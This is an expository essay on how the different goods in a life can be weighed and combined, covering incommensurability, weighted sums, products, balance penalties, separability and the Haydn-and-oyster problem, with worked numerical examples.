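# Weighing the different goods in a life: incommensurability, parity and rules for adding goods up

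## The goods in a life and what it means to weigh them

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a person's life goes for that person, which is broader than health or contentment. Its ingredients are prudential goods, which make a life better for the person who lives it, in themselves and not only for what they lead to. Pleasure and friendship are the usual examples. Money and sleep do not count, because their value lies in what they make possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* contrasts prudential value with other kinds: the serenity of a Vermeer is good without being good for the painting, and a gift to charity may be morally good while it remains an open question whether it makes the giver's own life better.

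Most people would name several prudential goods, and a lot of ordinary deliberation is about giving up some of one to get more of another. Someone who takes a better job in a distant city and sees less of old friends, for example, would like to know whether their life as a whole has got better.

### What a list of goods leaves out

Theories that name several basic prudential goods are usually called "objective list theories". In *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013), Guy Fletcher proposes six: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Brad Hooker lists five: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. He considers adding a morally good life but decides against it.

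Even if one of these lists is correct, it does not settle any choice in which one good rises and another falls. Fletcher makes no claim about the relative importance of his six goods, but he mentions two possibilities. All six might contribute equally, with some degree of any one of them being enough for a good life. Or they might contribute unequally, with some of them necessary, so that a life without friendship, say, could never be a good one, however much achievement it contained. Two people could therefore agree on every item and still disagree about whether a brilliant, friendless career made for a good life. Fletcher adds that his list covers only the positive side of well-being, so the bad things in a life would need their own list and presumably their own weights.

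The gap is partly due to the method philosophers use to draw up such lists. Hooker imagines two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of some candidate good. If that life is better for the person who lives it, and no difference in the other goods explains why, the candidate goes on the list. Fletcher recommends much the same test. The test isolates one good by holding everything else fixed, so even a complete list produced this way would not show how much of one good would make up for a loss of another.

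Theron Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, observes that the amounts of the various goods in a life do not alone determine how well off the person is overall. Some philosophers hold that a life with no pleasure cannot be good on balance, whatever else it contains. Others deny this, though both groups may count knowledge and friendship as goods. The goods may not simply add up, either. Eden Lin (2024), in *Pleasure, Pain, and Pluralism about Well-Being*, describes a puzzle about a life with no pleasure and two years of unrelenting agony. Intuitively, there is a limit to how well such a life can go, but if anything besides pleasure is a basic good, enough of it would seem to raise the life above any limit. Sarch, in *Multi-Component Theories of Well-being and Their Structure*, says that the mathematical structure of certain theories with several components had received too little attention,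 and argues that the simplest of them fails.

Hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only prudential good and pain the only bad, avoid having to weigh different goods only if pleasure is really one thing. Fletcher treats their view as a list with one item, which leaves nothing to weigh it against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) points out that a hedonist has to show that pleasure is one thing, since it is not obvious what eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo have in common as experiences. A hedonist can reply that colours also differ greatly and are all still colours. But the differences between pleasures may still matter to a choice. Michael Stocker has argued that the sharp rush of hearing good news and the slow pleasure of an afternoon on the beach are distinct enough to conflict. John Stuart Mill went further and held that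 some pleasures are more valuable than others by their nature, whatever their amount. Even Jeremy Bentham, who wanted only amounts, measured pleasure by both its intensity and its duration, so he needed some way to compare a short, intense pleasure with a long, mild one.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks a theory of well-being would have to explain how the different elements of well-being compare, and he doubts that anyone will produce one, because so much depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being replies that people can and do weigh the elements of their own good against one another, for instance when they consider a highly paid job many miles from family and friends. That seems right, but it doesn't show that people follow a general rule when they weigh these things, so Scanlon could accept it and still deny that there is such a rule.

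### What people compare, and in what respect

People choose between particular things, such as a certain friendship and a certain career. A ranking of the goods themselves would instead compare abstract values, such as friendship and achievement, which people never choose between. The things people do choose between usually carry several goods at once. A career, for example, can bring achievement, some pleasure, and colleagues who become friends.

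Asking which of two values matters more in the abstract can mislead. On Ruth Chang's account in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), one abstract value seems to rank above another because it matters more in most concrete cases, and there can be exceptions. In her example, human life surely matters more than the pleasure of eating well, but an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for twenty hours a day does not have her values wrong if she works sixteen and spends some of the remaining hours over fine meals.

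Comparisons also need a respect in which to compare. One stick can be longer or heavier than another, but not simply greater. Chang argues that "better" works the same way. The complete statement is "X is better than Y with respect to V", and she calls V the covering consideration. Two careers might resist comparison with respect to well-being but be easy to compare with respect to financial security. For trade-offs within one life, the covering consideration is how good the life is for the person who lives it. What a career does for strangers, or what someone owes to an ailing parent, counts in this comparison only so far as it makes the person's own life go better or worse. It may still be an excellent reason of another kind for choosing one way.

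### Three claims that share a word

Discussions of these trade-offs often use the word "incommensurable". The Pythagoreans first applied the idea to the side and the diagonal of a square, whose lengths do not stand in a ratio of whole numbers. As Chang observes, both lengths can be placed on the scale of real numbers, so the original incommensurable pair had a common measure after all. The two lengths could also be compared, since the diagonal is obviously longer. In writing about value, the word now covers at least three distinct claims.

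*The goods lack a common unit.* A common unit requires a cardinal scale, which measures the size of differences, as a thermometer does for temperature. If friendship and achievement share no such scale, it makes no sense to call a friendship twenty units better than a promotion, or three times as good. Chang uses "incommensurable" only in this sense. She stresses that little follows from it, since people can rank things by importance without measuring the gaps between them. Bernard Williams thought the assumption that weighing requires a common unit was powerful and entirely baseless, because people weigh aesthetic considerations against economic ones without first turning both into some third thing.

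*Some options have no place in a single ranking.* This claim, which is about options rather than the goods they carry, is that sometimes neither of two options is better and yet they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls such options "incommensurable", and this report uses the word in that sense from here on. If such pairs exist, no ranking of options by how good they are is complete, because in a complete ranking one of any two options is at least as good as the other. An incomplete ranking can still be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Suppose someone ranks one life at least as high as another exactly when it has at least as much of every good. This ranking is transitive, but it has gaps wherever one life has more friendship and the other more achievement,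 as in nearly all the cases that trouble people. The best-known argument for real gaps, the small-improvement argument, is based on what happens when one of the two options gets slightly better.

Two options are "incomparable" if no positive value relation holds between them. This is a stronger term than "incommensurable", but the two terms apply to different cases only if there is some relation besides better, worse and equally good, as Chang believes there is.

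*One good always outranks another.* On this view, any amount of the higher good is better than any amount of the lower. Philosophers call this trumping or strong superiority. In Chang's example, the use of one's limbs trumps eating chocolate, so no quantity of chocolate could equal the use of even a little finger. James Griffin discussed trumping as a form of incommensurability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values notes that trumping is compatible with cardinal measurement. It is also nearly the opposite of a gap in the ranking, since it ranks any two options that differ in the higher good.

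A person who says that friendship and career success are incommensurable could mean any of these, and the practical consequences differ greatly. If friendship trumps success, the choice is easy for anyone who knows which option holds more friendship. If the two merely lack a common unit, one option may still be clearly better. Comparing the lives leaves the choice undecided only if some options fall into gaps in the ranking.

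### Weights, and a posting abroad

An example with numbers can show what weighing involves, if we set aside the doubts about units. A woman has to choose between a posting abroad and a job near home. The posting would bring her more achievement but leave her much less time with friends. The table scores her life under each option on the three goods that appear in both Fletcher's list and Hooker's.

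| | Achievement | Friendship | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting abroad | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Job near home | 4 | 7 | 5 |

These scores are stipulated, and the example assumes that each good comes in amounts we can do arithmetic with. Pleasure is the same on both sides, so the choice depends on the other two goods.

An aggregation rule takes the amounts of each good in a life and returns the life's overall value or rank. The simplest kind multiplies each amount by a weight and adds the results:

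*overall value = (weight of achievement × achievement) + (weight of friendship × friendship) + (weight of pleasure × pleasure)*

A weight is how much a unit of one good counts towards the overall value of a life, relative to a unit of another. The weights fix the trade-off rate between two goods, which is how much of one exactly makes up for the loss of one unit of the other. If a unit of friendship counts for 1.5 and a unit of achievement for 1, then two-thirds of a unit of friendship makes up for the loss of one unit of achievement. A weighted sum also guarantees a complete and transitive ranking, because it assigns every life a number and numbers can always be ordered. This follows from the arithmetic, so it is not evidence that lives themselves can be ranked this way. There are other aggregation rules, some of which do not involve adding.

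If all three goods have a weight of 1, the posting scores higher, 17 to 16. If the weight of friendship alone rises to 1.5, the job near home scores higher, 19.5 to 18.5, though nothing in either life has changed. A woman who knew everything about what each job would bring, and was certain which goods belonged on the list, could still favor either job.

The effect of equal weights depends on the units in which the goods are measured, so equal weights are not neutral, even when there is no reason to favour any good. Friendship, for example, has no natural unit. If friendship in the table were measured in units half as large, every friendship score would double, and "equal" weights would give friendship twice the influence.

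Giving each good a fixed weight is a simplification. Hooker holds that each good has diminishing marginal value, meaning that each further unit adds less value to a life than the unit before. A significant achievement adds a lot to a life that has plenty of pleasure but no other achievements, and less to a life that already has many achievements. Hooker's claim is that even the same amount of pleasure benefits a person less when their life already has a lot of it. This is different from the tenth doughnut giving less pleasure than the first, where the amount of pleasure itself falls. He uses the idea of diminishing marginal value to argue that friendship is more than a kind of achievement, since a life full of achievement but without friends would gain hugely from a single friendship.

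Another of Hooker's examples concerns an aunt or uncle who can pay for either a niece's very pleasant week at the beach or a week off work in which a nephew would finish a musical score. Hooker says the comparison should be between how much each would benefit, which depends on how much pleasure her life already contains and how much achievement his does. If he is right, the woman with the posting cannot use one trade-off rate throughout her life, because losing a friend harms her more when she has fewer left. But Hooker's argument assumes diminishing marginal value, which admirers of single-minded lives may want to dispute. The main difficulty also remains, because we can know that friendship counts for less as it accumulates without knowing how much it counted for to begin with.

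Chang's view of covering considerations suggests one possible source for the right weights. She says that whether accomplishment matters more than pleasure depends on one's substantive conception of what makes a life go well, and on a sybaritic conception pleasure may well matter more. The same could hold for friendship and achievement. But then the woman needs to know which conception to use. If it is simply her own, it may not be definite enough to tell a weight of 1 from a weight of 1.5, and she might be mistaken about what is good for her. If some conception is correct whatever she thinks, the lists and the tests behind them have not shown which one it is.

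## The all-round life and the specialised life: adding goods up

A person who knew exactly how much each good mattered would still have to decide how the goods combine, including whether a life with a great deal of one good and little of the others goes as well as a life that spreads the same total over several. The philosopher Thomas Hurka argued in *The Well-Rounded Life* (1987) that balance is, other things being equal, good for the person who has it. Leonardo da Vinci is the obvious model, but Hurka thought that discussing only him would set the standard too high. People with ordinary gifts can also divide their activities among different goods, and he held that doing so gives their lives "an intrinsically desirable shape".

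Matthew Hammerton's *Well-Being and Meaning in Life* compares two lives that contain the same total quantity of goods. One person becomes an exceptional moral leader in her community and has little time left for learning, art or close relationships. Another does moderately well in all four areas. Hammerton finds the rounded life better for the person living it, although the two lives would be equally good if only the total mattered. Hurka goes further and holds that a rounded life can be better even when its total is somewhat smaller.

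Hurka presented his view with indifference curves, a tool from economics. One axis of the graph measures knowledge and the other measures achievement, so each point stands for a life. Each curve joins lives that are equally good, and curves further from the origin join better lives. Hurka's curves bow towards the origin because, on his view, the relative value of another unit of knowledge depends on how much of each good the life already has. If a unit of knowledge always made up for the same amount of achievement, the curves would be straight, sloping lines. Someone with plenty of achievement and little knowledge could give up several units of achievement for one of knowledge and be better off, but the same exchange would make someone in the opposite position worse off. If a life with 8 units of knowledge and 2 of achievement is exactly as good as a life with 2 and 8, then a life with 5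 of each is better than both.

### The dilettante and the specialist

One objection is that this view recommends dabbling. A person who gives equal time to science, music, politics and friendship may end up mediocre at all of them, and it would be odd if that were the best life. Hurka replies that balance remains an ideal in principle, but two facts about effort affect which lives people can achieve. Dividing effort too finely can lower the total good in a life, because many pursuits require sustained attention to do well. Hurka calls this the "dilettante's disadvantage". Extreme specialists can also lower the total by putting all their effort into one pursuit, through the "costs of concentration". Hurka concludes that for most people the best life involves moderate specialisation.

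Some invented numbers show how the pieces fit together. Suppose a person can divide her effort in three ways.

| | Knowledge | Achievement | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All effort on knowledge | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Most effort on knowledge | 9 | 3 | 12 | 27 |
| Effort split evenly | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

Multiplying the goods favours balanced lives in a way that adding them does not, yet both methods rank the moderate specialist first. Hurka's practical advice therefore gives little support to his claim about balance, since someone who cared only about the total could give the same advice. The advice also depends on how much of each good a given effort brings. If an even split brought 5.5 of each good, its product would be about 30, which would put it first.

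The size of the dilettante's disadvantage depends partly on how one measures a single good. Richard Kraut, reviewing Hurka's later book *The Best Things in Life*, describes a scheme on which four minor pieces of knowledge are worth one unit each, while a truth that explains all four is worth five, one for itself and one for each fact it explains. This strongly favours depth, since someone who learns the four facts and the law behind them has nine units, while someone who learns five unrelated facts has five. Kraut objects that the scheme ranks a theoretical physicist's knowledge far above that of a historian who has written a biography of Hitler, because history contains no chains of explanatory laws. If he is right, some of the apparent advantage of specialising comes from a doubtful way of counting.

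Charles Darwin is the standard real case. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall observed that Darwin's scientific work had extinguished his once keen imagination, and asked who would want the origin of species left undiscovered so that its discoverer could still enjoy Wordsworth. Darwin reportedly told one of his daughters that, if he had his life again, he would read a few lines of poetry every day. Hammerton sides with Darwin as far as well-being goes. Darwin found natural selection early in his adult life and then spent years filling notebooks, so he would probably still have produced a substantial body of work had he done a little less science. This is plausible, but a defender of the plain sum could agree, because a daily poem might even have raised Darwin's total if it took very little away from his science.

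Hammerton still has to explain why the lopsided lives of people like Einstein and Picasso seem so enviable. He answers that people judge lives in two ways. How well a life goes depends on both the quantity of goods and their balance, while how meaningful it is depends on quantity alone. On this account, an artist who sacrifices everything to her art may sensibly choose a more meaningful life that goes less well for her. If he is right, admiration for Einstein is no evidence that balance is irrelevant to well-being. But his explanation requires people to keep the two judgements apart, and it isn't clear that they can.

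### Four rules for the posting abroad

Bowed curves fit more than one aggregation rule. These rules rank the options differently for the woman who has to choose between a posting abroad (achievement *a* = 9, friendship *f* = 3, pleasure *p* = 5) and a job near home (*a* = 4, *f* = 7, *p* = 5).

The first rule is the weighted sum. Its indifference curves are straight because its weights are fixed. With equal weights, one unit of friendship makes up for the loss of one unit of achievement, no matter how few friends the woman has.

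A second rule keeps the addition but gives each good diminishing marginal value. Before adding, it converts each amount with a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root:

*overall value = √a + √f + √p*

If we take the square root of the amount of each good before adding, going from 3 to 4 units of friendship adds 0.27 to the overall value, and going from 7 to 8 adds 0.18. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, use this rule to show how balance can matter without being a good in its own right. A life that scores 49 on each of two goods gets 14, and a life that scores 100 and 0 gets 10, although the second has the larger total. The curves bow because an extra unit of a good adds more value when there is less of that good. This explains Hammerton's judgement about the moral leader just as well as a special value of balance would. The square root rises without limit,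 but other functions level off at a ceiling, which allows for goods that no amount of another can match.

A third rule multiplies:

*overall value = a × f × p*

When all the scores are above zero, multiplying them ranks lives in the same order as adding their logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms and a higher product always has a higher logarithm. So the product rule ranks these lives as a sum with diminishing marginal value would, with the logarithm in place of the square root, even though each good seems to magnify the others. The logarithm flattens faster than the square root. At the margin of the posting, a further unit of friendship is worth one unit of achievement on the plain sum, about 1.7 on the square-root rule and 3 on the product.

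The fourth rule adds a separate term for balance. A simple version takes the sum and subtracts a penalty for the gap between the highest and the lowest score:

*overall value = a + f + p − k × (highest − lowest)*

The number *k* is the weight given to balance. With *k* at one half, the posting loses 3 points for its gap of 6, and the job near home loses 1.5 for its gap of 3.

| Rule | Posting abroad | Job near home | Posting, every friendship score raised by 1 | Job, every friendship score raised by 1 |
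|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 17 | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| Sum of square roots | 6.97 | 6.88 | 7.24 | 7.06 |
| Product | 135 | 140 | 180 | 160 |
| Sum less half the gap | 14 | 14.5 | 15.5 | 15 |

The first two columns of scores show that the woman's choice can depend on the rule even when she has settled what the goods are and has no reason to favour one of them. It can still depend on the rule if she accepts diminishing marginal value. The square-root rule and the product both include it, but they put different jobs first because the marginal value of each good falls faster under the product.

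### Where the scales start

The last two columns describe the same two jobs, with only the starting point of the friendship scale changed. Suppose the questionnaire used to measure friendship had numbered its answers from 1 instead of 0. Every friendship score would then be one point higher. The posting still has the higher sum, because both options gain the same point. But it now also has the higher product, 180 to 160, whereas the job near home had the higher product before. Adding more than a fifth of a point to each friendship score is enough to reverse the ranking by product.

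Ranking by product depends on the ratios between scores. On the original scale, the posting has 9/4 = 2.25 times the achievement of the job near home, and the job has 7/3 = 2.33 times the friendship of the posting, so the job wins. When the friendship scores become 4 and 8, the friendship ratio drops to 2 and the posting wins. Ranking by sum depends only on differences. The posting has five more units of achievement and four fewer of friendship wherever either scale starts, so it always has the higher sum.

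The usual comparison is with temperature. Celsius is an interval scale, on which the sizes of differences are meaningful but the zero is a convention. Length has a ratio scale, on which zero means no length. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) asks what it would take to add up the well-being of different people. If two systems are each at 2°C, Nebel points out, there is no sense in which their temperatures add up to 4°C. The 4 is the sum of two differences from the freezing point of water. Likewise, if achievement and friendship within one life have only interval scales, the posting's score of 17 is not an amount of well-being. The woman can still use the sums to rank her two options, provided she has the right weights.

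Weights bring back the problem of units. Doubling every friendship score can change which life ranks higher under an equally weighted sum. Multiplying the scores avoids this problem, because the doubling then doubles both lives' products and leaves their order the same, but it requires a zero for each good. The square-root rule depends on both the units and the zeros, as Hedden and Muñoz acknowledge when they assume ratio scales, scores that never fall below zero and goods that can be compared with each other.

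Nebel adds that calling a level zero does not make it a true zero. Philosophers have suggested several zero points for a whole life, including the value of a life that never gets better or worse and the value of never existing, but all of them are controversial. Single goods may be easier, since having no friends looks like a natural zero for friendship. But multiplying the scores then gives a friendless life a value of zero whatever else it contains. Multiplying also makes no sense once scores can be negative, since a life with two bad components would come out positive. It is therefore reasonable only for someone who thinks each good is necessary for a life to have any value, and who knows what having none of that good amounts to.

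### Goods that enhance each other

The sum, the square-root rule and the product share a property called separability. If two lives contain the same amount of some good, that shared amount makes no difference to which life is better. Both of the woman's options bring 5 units of pleasure, so under any of these rules she can ignore pleasure when comparing them. Nebel describes a similar condition for length. If one rod is longer than another, it stays longer when you join the same third rod to the end of each.

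Separability matters because addition requires little else. If a ranking is complete, transitive and without sudden jumps, at least three goods make a difference to it, and it is separable for every group of goods, then it can be proved that a sum of functions, one for each good, can represent it. Someone who objects to adding goods up has to reject one of these conditions, and separability is the natural one to question.

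The rule with a balance term violates it. With 5 units of pleasure in each option, the job near home scores higher, 14.5 to 14. With 9 units in each, the posting scores higher, 18 to 17.5, because the extra pleasure makes the job near home less balanced but doesn't change the balance of the posting.

A more familiar reason for doubt is that some goods seem to enhance each other. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values its parts would have on their own, and called this the principle of organic unities. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, describes how Derek Parfit, Susan Wolf and Shelly Kagan apply the principle to a single life. On their theories, what is good for a person is a whole that combines a subjective state such as pleasure with an objective one such as knowledge, and neither is enough on its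 own.

Suppose, for instance, that friendship is worth more to someone who enjoys it, and that this rule captures how much more:

*overall value = a + p + (f × p ÷ 5)*

When pleasure is 5 for both options, the rule gives the same result as the plain sum, 17 for the posting and 16 for the job near home. When pleasure is 10 for both, the job near home scores higher, by 28 to 25. So the woman can no longer ignore pleasure just because both options have the same amount of it.

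Goods that go together are not always counterexamples to separability. Friends often help people to achieve things, and achievement can bring pleasure, but these are causal effects that the scores already include. A counterexample needs two goods that are worth more in combination than the amounts of each would suggest. Enjoying a friendship seems a fair candidate. A defender of addition can respond by putting "enjoyed friendship" on the list as a further good. This makes the total come out right, but anyone could do the same for every counterexample, and separability would then no longer rule anything out.

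Sarch, in *Multi-Component Theories of Well-being and Their Structure*, looks for a rule that is more complex than a plain sum but still definite. He starts from the most common way of bringing objective elements into a theory of well-being, which he calls the adjustment strategy, and argues that it faces a problem that theories with several components avoid. He rejects the simplest of those theories but finds another, the Discount/Inflation Theory, particularly promising. To illustrate discounting and inflating in general, suppose a rule (not Sarch's own) counts a person's enjoyment at half its value when their life contains little achievement and at one and a half times its value when it contains a lot. Under this rule, we can't tell what a unit of enjoyment is worth without knowing how much achievement the life contains.

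### An argument for adding

In *The Reasons Aggregation Theorem*, Ralph Wedgwood argues for addition from premises that don't involve adding. His subject is reasons for action, which he thinks rest on values such as self-interest, fidelity and fairness, but the reasoning also applies if we replace these values with the goods in a life.

Wedgwood first assumes that each value can be measured on an interval scale that covers uncertain prospects as well as certain outcomes. A gamble's score is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and overall goodness is measured on the same kind of scale. He then assumes two Pareto principles. If two options score equally on every value, they are equally good overall. If A scores at least as high as B on every value and higher on at least one, A is better overall. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under conditions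 like these, the welfare of a society must be a weighted sum of the welfare of its members. Wedgwood applies the theorem to values and concludes that an option's overall goodness must be a weighted sum of its scores on each value.

Wedgwood's conclusion is less restrictive than it sounds, because how strongly a value favours an option need not be proportional to the amount of the value. He wants to allow that a cautious person can reasonably prefer 100 units of well-being for certain to an even chance of 200 or nothing, so he lets each extra unit add less support for an option than the one before. The square-root rule and the sum of logarithms both fit this pattern, so the woman with the posting cannot use his argument to choose between them.

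It does exclude a separate value for balance, but only by assuming something that people who value balance would reject. Imagine two gambles on the toss of a coin. In the first, heads gives a life with 9 units of achievement and 1 of friendship, and tails gives the reverse. In the second, heads gives 9 units of both and tails gives 1 of both. Each good, taken separately, has an even chance of being 9 or 1 in either gamble, so Wedgwood's first Pareto principle makes the gambles equally good. But the first is certain to produce a lopsided life and the second a balanced one. Someone who thinks that balance matters in itself, or that friendship and achievement enhance each other, would prefer the second gamble and have no reason to accept the principle in this case.

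The different values have no common scale, so Wedgwood thinks the weights express the agent's own judgement of how important each value is. He does not claim that the theorem supplies them. There may be one correct set of weights or a range of admissible ones. Philosophers such as Jonathan Dancy hold that the force of a reason depends on its whole context. Family loyalty, for example, may count for nothing when someone sits on a committee awarding government contracts. Wedgwood replies that the context can first settle which values count and how heavily, and the values can then be added up. This reply makes his view hard to refute, but it also means that the weights that suit one choice in a life may be no guide to the next.

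### Whether more of a good can make a life worse

Under the sum, the square-root rule and the product, a life gets better if it gains some of one good and loses nothing else. Hedden and Muñoz defend a general version of this claim, which they call Strong Pareto: if A is better than B along one dimension of value and at least as good along all the others, then A is better overall. Ruth Chang denies it. In her example, a life that differs from another only in having more pleasure may not be better, because too much pleasure may make it unbalanced. She gives similar examples from outside well-being, such as a murder-mystery epilogue that might add literary merit of a certain kind to *Pride and Prejudice* and still spoil the novel.

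Hedden and Muñoz put numbers on the case of the pleasant life. The original life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and the altered one scores 100 and 50. They argue that if imbalance makes the second life worse, then it is worse along a dimension that Chang has left out, which is balance. They suggest scoring balance at minus two times the difference between the other two scores, which gives the first life 0 for balance and the second −100. If we add the three scores, the first life gets 100 and the second gets 50. The second life is then worse, as Chang says it may be, but it is no longer at least as good along every dimension, so the case is not a counterexample to Strong Pareto. If balance can't be a dimension for some reason, Hedden and Muñoz deny that the second life is worse at all, because it is far better in one way and no worse in any other.

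They treat Chang's claim that a philosopher can have too much of some kind of talent in much the same way. If talent is good only up to a point, the dimension of value is closeness to the ideal amount of talent, not talent itself. They compare this to a latte, which is better the closer it comes to the right ratio of milk to coffee.

This protects the principle but makes it somewhat less useful. The woman with the posting wants to know whether more pleasure, with nothing else changed, would make her life better. She cannot learn this from Strong Pareto, because a fall in balance might count as a change in something else. Wedgwood's view also makes it hard to treat balance as a dimension. To avoid counting anything twice, he requires that none of the values on the list depend on the others, and balance depends entirely on them. Hedden and Muñoz could reply that, by their definition, a dimension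 need only be a distinct way of being good or bad, and that being lopsided is a distinct way of being bad.

A person can care about balance without following Chang this far. Under the rule that subtracts *k* times the gap, an extra unit of the highest good adds one point to the sum and takes away *k*, so the life still improves as long as *k* is less than 1. With *k* at one half, the woman can favour the job near home for its balance without ever counting more pleasure as a loss. The factor of two that Hedden and Muñoz chose to accommodate Chang has stranger results. A life that went from 50 and 50 to 100 and 51 would have more of both pleasure and meaning, yet its score would drop from 100 to 53.

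Hammerton leaves open whether such trade-offs are ever justified, but he suggests that each increase in imbalance does more damage than the one before. If that damage grows without limit while the goods themselves add up, at some point more of the highest good must make the life worse. So his suggestion may commit him to an answer to the question he hoped to leave open.

Chang's example is probably appealing partly because, in ordinary life, people who double their pleasure usually give up something else to do it, often time or attention they used to give to other people. Chang stipulates that nothing like this is lost, but it is difficult to imagine the case without unknowingly assuming such a loss.

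### The same choice in published indices

Organisations that combine several measures into one number must also choose between these rules. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head. It ranks countries rather than individual lives, but the arithmetic is the same. Until 2010 the index was an ordinary average of three component scores, so a higher income score could offset a lower life expectancy score at a constant rate. In 2010 the programme switched to the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three scores. This makes a very low score on one component harder to offset with high scores on the others.

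The change was meant to stop countries from neglecting any one component, but it also implied that a year of life in a very poor country was worth almost no money, which many users of the index may not have expected. In "Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index", the economist Martin Ravallion calculated how much income per head would exactly make up for the loss of one year of life expectancy. The answer was about 50 US cents a year for Zimbabwe and close to $9,000 for the richest countries. Zimbabwe's income was then barely above the minimum that the index uses as its zero, so its income score was almost nothing, and a few more cents raised it by a large proportion. Because the index multiplies the component scores, that counts for as much as raising the life expectancy score by the same proportion.

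The geometric mean accounts for only part of the gap between rich and poor countries in the dollar value the index gives to a year of life. The index uses the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar already counted for much more in a poor country under the old average. With life expectancy scaled from 20 to 85 years and income from $100 to $75,000, the old average would value a year of life at about $100 in a country with an income of $1,000 per head, and at about $5,100 in one with $50,000. If life expectancy is 55 in the first country and 80 in the second, the geometric mean gives about $66 and $5,200. The two methods differ drastically only for countries very close to the minimum income, where the position of the zero matters most.

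The Flourishing AI Benchmark of 2025 also uses a geometric mean. It scores language models on how well their answers support seven areas of a person's life, including relationships, health, finances and faith. A model with 80 points in six areas and 20 in the seventh would have an arithmetic mean of 71 but a geometric mean of about 66. Hurka's case for balance does not obviously support this choice, because it concerns goods combined in one person's life. Someone who asks a chatbot only about a pension loses nothing if it is poor at discussing faith. Weighting the seven areas equally is also a substantive judgement, since a given percentage improvement in the faith score raises the overall result as much as the same percentage improvement in the health score.

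## Haydn and the oyster: goods that no amount of another can match

In *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), Roger Crisp imagines a soul in heaven waiting for a life on earth. An angel offers it the two lives that are left. One is that of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success and good company, and die at 77. The other is an oyster's, which contains only mild bodily pleasure, rather like lying drunk in a warm bath. Nobody ever wants the oyster's life, so the angel offers to make it as long as the soul likes. Crisp asks whether any length would make it the better choice.

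If the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years, a long enough life as the oyster must be worth more than Haydn's. Suppose a year as Haydn is worth a thousand times as much as a year as the oyster. Haydn lived for 77 years, so the oyster's life would overtake his after 77,000. Taking the square root of the total amount of each good before adding the goods together would only postpone this, because square roots rise without limit.

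In 1927, the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a million years of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure with an "oyster-like" life with very little consciousness and very slightly more pleasure than pain. He thought the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and he predicted that many people would find this conclusion repugnant. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, finds it repugnant and looks for a way to avoid it.

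### Any amount, or enough

The idea that no amount of one good can match another is much older than Crisp's example. Mill held that one pleasure is superior in quality to another if people who know both well would not give it up for any amount of the other. In 1930, W. D. Ross made a bolder claim about virtue and pleasure. He thought it likely that even the smallest amount of virtue is worth more than any amount of pleasure, because virtue starts at a higher point on the scale of value than pleasure ever reaches.

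In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin distinguished two ways one good can be superior to another. In trumping, any amount of the first good is better than any amount of the second. In discontinuity, which is weaker, a large enough amount of the first is better than any amount of the second. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, call these strong and weak superiority.

Ross's claim is about strong superiority, but Griffin's own example needs only weak superiority. He thought that fifty years at a very high level, with good relationships, some understanding of life, an appreciation of beauty and a chance to accomplish something, outrank any number of years at a level where none of these is possible. His view leaves open whether a single afternoon at the high level would outrank them too. Most people who choose Haydn are choosing a life of 77 years, so their choice supports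 weak superiority but doesn't show that they accept strong superiority.

The difference matters to the woman choosing between a posting abroad and a job near home. If friendship were strongly superior to achievement, she should take the job near home, which scores 7 for friendship against the posting's 3. She should take it even if it scored only 3.01 for friendship and the posting offered ten times as much achievement. Few people who say that friends come first mean that such a small gain in friendship outweighs so much achievement.

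Which good is superior can also depend on what someone already has. In an appendix to Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's *Millian Superiorities*, John Broome and Rabinowicz give the example of food and entertainment. For a person who is short of food, any improvement in nourishment may be better than any change in entertainment, while for a well-fed person the reverse may be true. Similarly, a person with almost no friends might rank friendship above achievement in this way, but not permanently.

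### Priority without infinite values

It is tempting to think that if no number of oyster years can match Haydn's life, his life must be infinitely valuable. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz trace this thought to the assumption that values add up. Without that assumption, quite small numbers are enough. Suppose that *n* years as an oyster are worth

*10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)*

One year is then worth 1, ten years about 6.5, and fifty years about 9.95. Every extra year makes the life better, but no number of years brings it to 10. If Haydn's life is worth 15, no length of oyster life can match it. But a short stretch of Haydn's life might be worth only 2, and three years as an oyster would be worth more, at 2.71. So Haydn's life is weakly but not strongly superior to the oyster's, and nothing in the example has infinite value.

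Infinite values would be a poor way to express the idea. Two great symphonies are surely better than one, but if each had infinite value, it would be hard to rank two above one. Infinite values would also make it hard to compare gambles. The usual way to value a gamble is to multiply the value of the prize by its probability. Any fraction of infinity is still infinite, so a one-in-a-million chance of Haydn's life would be worth as much as a near certainty of it.

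A weakness of the formula is that it gives the oyster's pleasure diminishing marginal value. The first year adds 1 and the fiftieth adds less than 0.006. Nebel finds this hard to believe of a creature that can't get bored or remember its past. The second half of its life might feel exactly like the first, so it is unclear why it should be worth less. Griffin had the same worry, and said that some goods cannot add up to others even if each further unit keeps its full value.

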